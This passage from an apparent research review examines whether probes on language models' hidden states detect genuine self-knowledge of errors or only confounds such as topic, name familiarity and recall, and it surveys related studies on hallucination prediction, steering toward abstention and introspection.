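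Liang and colleagues also used their probe in training, combining its score with the consistency of repeated answers to sort questions into known, unknown and mixed. They then trained a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, to rank facts above admissions of uncertainty, and those admissions above made-up answers. Its rankings were right 82 to 89 percent of the time on unknown questions. It did worst on mixed questions, which the probing experiment had left out, ranking answers correctly only 58 to 78 percent of the time.

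Steering also needs to be targeted, because at high strengths it made Qwen3 4B Instruct abstain on roughly 60 to 80 percent of solvable problems, compared with 1 percent without steering. Xiros and colleagues fixed this by steering only at tokens where the knowledge probe put the probability that the problem was unsolvable above 0.5. The model then abstained more on unsolvable problems but rarely on solvable ones. Steering along the knowledge and verbalization directions together worked best in the 4B model, while the knowledge direction alone worked best in Qwen3 30B Instruct.

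The judgment comes from the probe, as in Miao and Ungar's corrections to stated confidence, so software could skip the steering and reply "unsolvable" whenever the probe's average score passes a cut-off. Changing the model's hidden states would be justified only if it worked better than this simpler rule.

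## Do probes read self-knowledge or something that goes with it?

Suppose a model knows a lot of science but little history. A probe could predict many of its errors just by detecting which questions are about history, and a probe on another model's hidden states could do this equally well. A probe could also detect whether the model is familiar with a name in the question, which is specific to that model but isn't the same as knowing the answer.

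### What the question gives away

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) measured how well a classifier can predict LLaMA-3-8B's errors without access to LLaMA. Seo et al. passed each question through sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to hold much factual knowledge. A classifier trained on sBERT's output predicted whether LLaMA would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets.

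The classifier could have used several clues other than self-knowledge. LLaMA's accuracy varied widely by subject. A question with two options is easier to get right by luck than an open one. Some answer keys were also incomplete. One listed only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so "mathematics" would count as an error. A classifier could learn which subjects had incomplete keys.

Seo and colleagues estimate the contribution of self-knowledge by subtraction:

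self-knowledge ≈ AUROC(probe on the model's hidden states) − AUROC(classifier on the small encoder)

On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, the probe scored 0.89 and the small encoder 0.83. When the test used subject areas that were absent from training, the probe fell to 0.70 and the encoder to 0.58. The probe had therefore relied heavily on the subject area, although its lead over the encoder grew from 0.06 to 0.13. On this harder test, LLaMA's token probability scored 0.73 when the prompt asked for a one-word answer, slightly better than the probe.

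The subtraction is only a rough guide because a small encoder may miss signs of difficulty that any large model would detect, and the formula would then count those signs as self-knowledge. Another model similar in size to the one being probed makes a better outside observer.

### Predicting one model's errors from another

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (*Generalized Correctness Models*, 2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether each model would answer MMLU questions correctly. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6 percent accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2 percent. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness. But Llama answers 78.3 percent of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have scored about the same. Neither model seems to have learned much about which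 questions Llama would miss, so this comparison had little chance of revealing any advantage Llama has in predicting itself.

When the predictors also saw the answer, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did. Qwen scores higher on MMLU, so it was probably better at checking the answers.

Xiao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, including its own. It predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's record, but it had about eight times as many examples. In a version that saw only the question and the chosen option, removing the name of the model that had answered barely lowered the AUROC, from 0.852 to 0.847, so the predictor evidently relied more on the answers than on which model gave them. This is good evidence that an outside predictor trained on a long record can predict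 errors well, but it doesn't show that a model's hidden states contain no private information.

*Masked by Consensus* tests whether a model's own hidden states predict its correctness better than another model's do, using linear probes on states from the question alone. For Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the researchers compared a probe on the model's own states with probes on the other two models and on an embedding model, which turns text into vectors but writes no answers. On the full factual tests, only Gemma's own states beat the best probe on another model, by at most 0.021 in AUROC. On mathematics, no model's own states did better.

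The paper argues that agreement between the models hides any private signal. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions. Suppose a probe could predict perfectly from Llama's hidden states whether Llama would be right. Without any information about Qwen, the same probe would correctly predict Qwen's success or failure on 80 out of 100 questions, and would be wrong on the 20 where the models differ.

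The researchers therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own states now had the advantage in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, by 0.015 to 0.034. In mathematics they still had no reliable advantage. The paper describes the factual advantage as about 5 percent, meaning the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

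share closed = (AUROC(own) − AUROC(best other)) / (1 − AUROC(best other))

The largest gap, 0.034 for Gemma on TriviaQA, was 6.8 percent of that distance. These figures imply that the best outside probe scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. The private signal is statistically reliable but far too weak to show which answers to trust. These scores are averages over layers, and a single layer can do better. In a later comparison that added a 32-billion-parameter model, Gemma's advantage on TriviaQA was 0.081 at the best layer.

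Testing only on disagreements handicaps the other models' probes, because anything they learned about their own model's success leads to wrong predictions on these questions. The embedding model doesn't produce answers, so its probe doesn't have this handicap, but probes on the models' own states outperformed it too. The handicap therefore probably doesn't explain their whole advantage.

The lack of an advantage in mathematics makes sense if a problem's difficulty depends mostly on its structure, which any competent model can represent. One of the two mathematics tests had only 142 to 216 disagreements per pair of models, but the other had more than 2,500 and gave the same result.

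In the factual tests, the advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew from about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, which fits the idea that the private signal comes from retrieving a memory. But when the researchers reduced each question to a list of its names and nouns, probes on the factual tests kept 54 to 75 percent of their above-chance performance. Such a list doesn't specify which fact the question asks for, so this part of the signal must reflect the topic or the model's familiarity with it.

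### Errors that look like recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. A model can retrieve the wrong thing from memory, so a sign of retrieval doesn't show that the answer is right.

Their example is a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name often appears near Chicago in the text models learn from. The same association would help the model answer a question about where he began his political career. By contrast, a model that has stored nothing about a Brenda Johnston might say she was born in Portland only because the sentence calls for a city.

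Cheang and colleagues separate these two kinds of error by blocking later tokens from attending to the person's name and measuring how much the next-token probabilities change. If "Chicago" becomes much less likely without access to "Barack Obama", the error depended on what the model associates with Obama. If "Portland" stays about as likely without access to "Brenda Johnston", the name contributed little. They call an error associated if the change is larger than the average change for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

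The questions in the experiment asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues then tested how well five signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 |
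| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The same pattern held for Mistral-7B and for agreement among repeated answers, which had an AUROC of 0.62 for LLaMA's associated errors and 0.84 for its unassociated ones.

This contrast arises partly because Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by how strongly the name affected the output. A signal that reflects the name's influence should therefore do well on unassociated errors and badly on associated ones. They acknowledge this for attention and ran further checks. Corrupting the hidden states at the name or at the last token also affected correct answers and associated errors similarly, and affected unassociated errors much less.

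Unassociated errors are easy to detect, apparently because their hidden states resemble one another, which lets a probe recognize them as a group. When little information about the person reaches the last token, the wording that the questions share dominates its hidden state. By layer 25, the hidden states for unassociated errors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 with one another, compared with about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors.

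A score of 0.69 on associated errors is still better than chance, while token probability was no better than guessing. So the hidden states contain some information about correctness that token probability lacks, but not enough to rely on.

Associated errors matter most for popular subjects, because a model must learn something about a person before it can draw on the wrong association. Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views.

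| Popularity | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors made up about 1 percent of all errors for the least-known subjects and 29 percent for the best-known. If users mostly ask about well-known people, a probe tested on obscure ones will look more reliable than it is in use. A familiar name can also make a model less likely to refuse, so both the model and the probe are likely to miss these errors.

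Training a model to refuse runs into the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to one kind of error, while still answering 1,000 questions it had got right. Training on unassociated errors made it refuse 82 percent of new questions that led to such errors, but training on associated errors made it refuse only 33 percent of new questions that led to those. The model trained on unassociated errors also refused 28 percent of the questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5 percent of those it had answered correctly. It had learned to refuse when it recalled little, which did not help it distinguish associated errors from correct answers.

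These results come from two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answering short questions about people. They also help explain the small advantage in *Masked by Consensus*. A model's own states may show whether it has retrieved something, which another model's states can't fully show, and retrieval often leads to the right answer. That would be real self-knowledge, but about whether the model recalled something rather than whether its answer is true.

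### What a model can report about itself

A model could also describe itself using internal states that outside observers can't reach, which philosophers call privileged access. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Looking Inward* by comparing how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well a second model predicts it.

"Looking Inward" describes an experiment in which Llama 3.1 70B was trained to answer questions about its own replies, such as what the second character of its reply to a given prompt would be. GPT-4o was trained on the same facts about Llama, and both models were then given new tasks. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 48.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8 percent. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4 percent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 percent on GPT-4o. Since each model was better at predicting itself, a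 difference in general ability can't explain both results.

Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that included no questions about the model itself. The model's predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time, so it wasn't just repeating facts it had memorized in the earlier training.

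But the advantage was limited to simple properties of short replies. Llama and GPT-4o were about equally good at predicting whether Llama would change its answer in response to a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" (74.5 percent correct for Llama and 76.5 percent for GPT-4o). Models also failed to predict properties of longer texts, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

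Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves by working out what they would say and then reading off the second character. Predicting whether an answer is correct requires more, because a model that can tell it would answer "Chicago" does not learn from this that the answer is wrong.

A model can also describe itself correctly using clues anyone could see. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tests whether models can report their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose words. Their accuracy was no better than chance or another model's guesses. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), which reviews this experiment, models generally reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting.

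Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection in a strong sense requires both privileged access and a report that comes from a representation of the model's own representations. They point out that all of a model's outputs depend on its hidden states, but nobody thinks a model is introspecting when it classifies a film review.

Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B had to predict labels derived from its own hidden states, after seeing some labelled examples. A classifier did as well or better using only the input token embeddings, before any layer had processed them. The researchers also shuffled the labels used to train the original probe, so that the direction it found no longer matched the meaning of the texts. Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always choosing the more common label. Its earlier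 success could therefore have come from the texts alone.

Other experiments steer a model toward a concept and ask whether it notices. Noticing requires internal information, because the text stays the same. But when Singh and colleagues pushed four open-weight models toward a concept using only the prompt, the models often reported that someone had altered their hidden states. They seem to have detected something unusual without being able to tell what caused it.

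### Information that is there before any training

Asking a model where a change occurred avoids some of the problems with yes-no questions. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the model's hidden states for one of them, and asked which sentence they had altered. Random guessing would be right 11.1 percent of the time. They repeated the test on versions of the model saved during training, keeping the strength and location of the change fixed.

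| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the probe could find the altered sentence almost every time while the model could only guess. This gap is weaker evidence that the model knew something it couldn't say than it appears, because a probe on the untrained network, with random weights, was already right 37.2 percent of the time, compared with 11.3 percent for a probe trained on shuffled labels. Some of what the probe reads is therefore a trace that attention carries forward from the altered sentence.

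The model's accuracy also depended on which layer Rubin and colleagues altered. The released model was right 89.6 percent of the time when they altered the first layer, but only 37.7 percent of the time when they altered layer 6. Failure in one setting is therefore weak evidence that a model can't report such changes at all.

### Changing the thing that the report describes

Even an accurate self-report may depend on something other than what it describes. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this causal bypass in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They trained Llama-3.2-1B to report how active one of its neurons (a single unit in a feed-forward network) was at a given token. On new text, the reports correlated strongly with the true values.

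They then replaced the neuron's value with a random one while the model was running. For many neurons, especially in late layers, the model's reports no longer followed the value. The model had apparently learned to estimate the neuron's usual activity from other information, as someone might guess the temperature from the date instead of checking a thermometer.

Tang and colleagues fixed much of this by including replaced values in the training:

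loss = w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on replaced values)

where w sets the balance, and a further term keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The reports then followed the replaced values much better. They also became more accurate for natural values on unfamiliar text such as Bengali, where the correlations learned from English are less dependable. The skill didn't extend to neurons or layers that were absent from training.

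A probe for errors could have the same fault as these reports. It may predict errors accurately on ordinary questions because familiarity and correctness usually go together, but fail when the model gets a familiar question wrong or an unfamiliar one right.

### Controls

The table lists controls that would help to separate self-knowledge from the things that usually accompany it.

| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
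|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the text of the question alone | The subject or wording gives the answer away |
| Test on subjects and question types absent from training | The probe has learned which categories the model does badly on |
| Train probes on other models' hidden states, and compare them where the models disagree | The question is hard for every model |
| Compare right and wrong answers about the same person | The probe detects a familiar name |
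| Report results for associated errors separately | The probe detects recall, whether or not the answer is right |
| Run the probe on a network with random weights | The information was easy to read from the input |
| Change the internal state without changing the text | The probe reads something that only accompanies that state |

None of these studies applies all of them. *Masked by Consensus* compares models on questions where they disagree but doesn't separate associated errors from the rest. Cheang and colleagues separate the errors but don't compare hidden states across models. Doing both would show whether a model has any private information about associated errors, which look like recall.

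Researchers can change what a model has learned, though they can't directly switch an answer from wrong to right inside it. They could train one copy of a model on true facts about some invented people and another copy on false ones, then ask both the same questions. The names would be equally familiar to both copies, and both would recall their answers with equal ease. But because the researchers would decide which facts counted as true, the false ones would have to conflict with something else the model knows. For example, a person's false birth date could be later than the publication of their first book. A probe that scored both copies' answers equally high would be reading recall. A lower score for the false answers would suggest that the model had registered the conflict.
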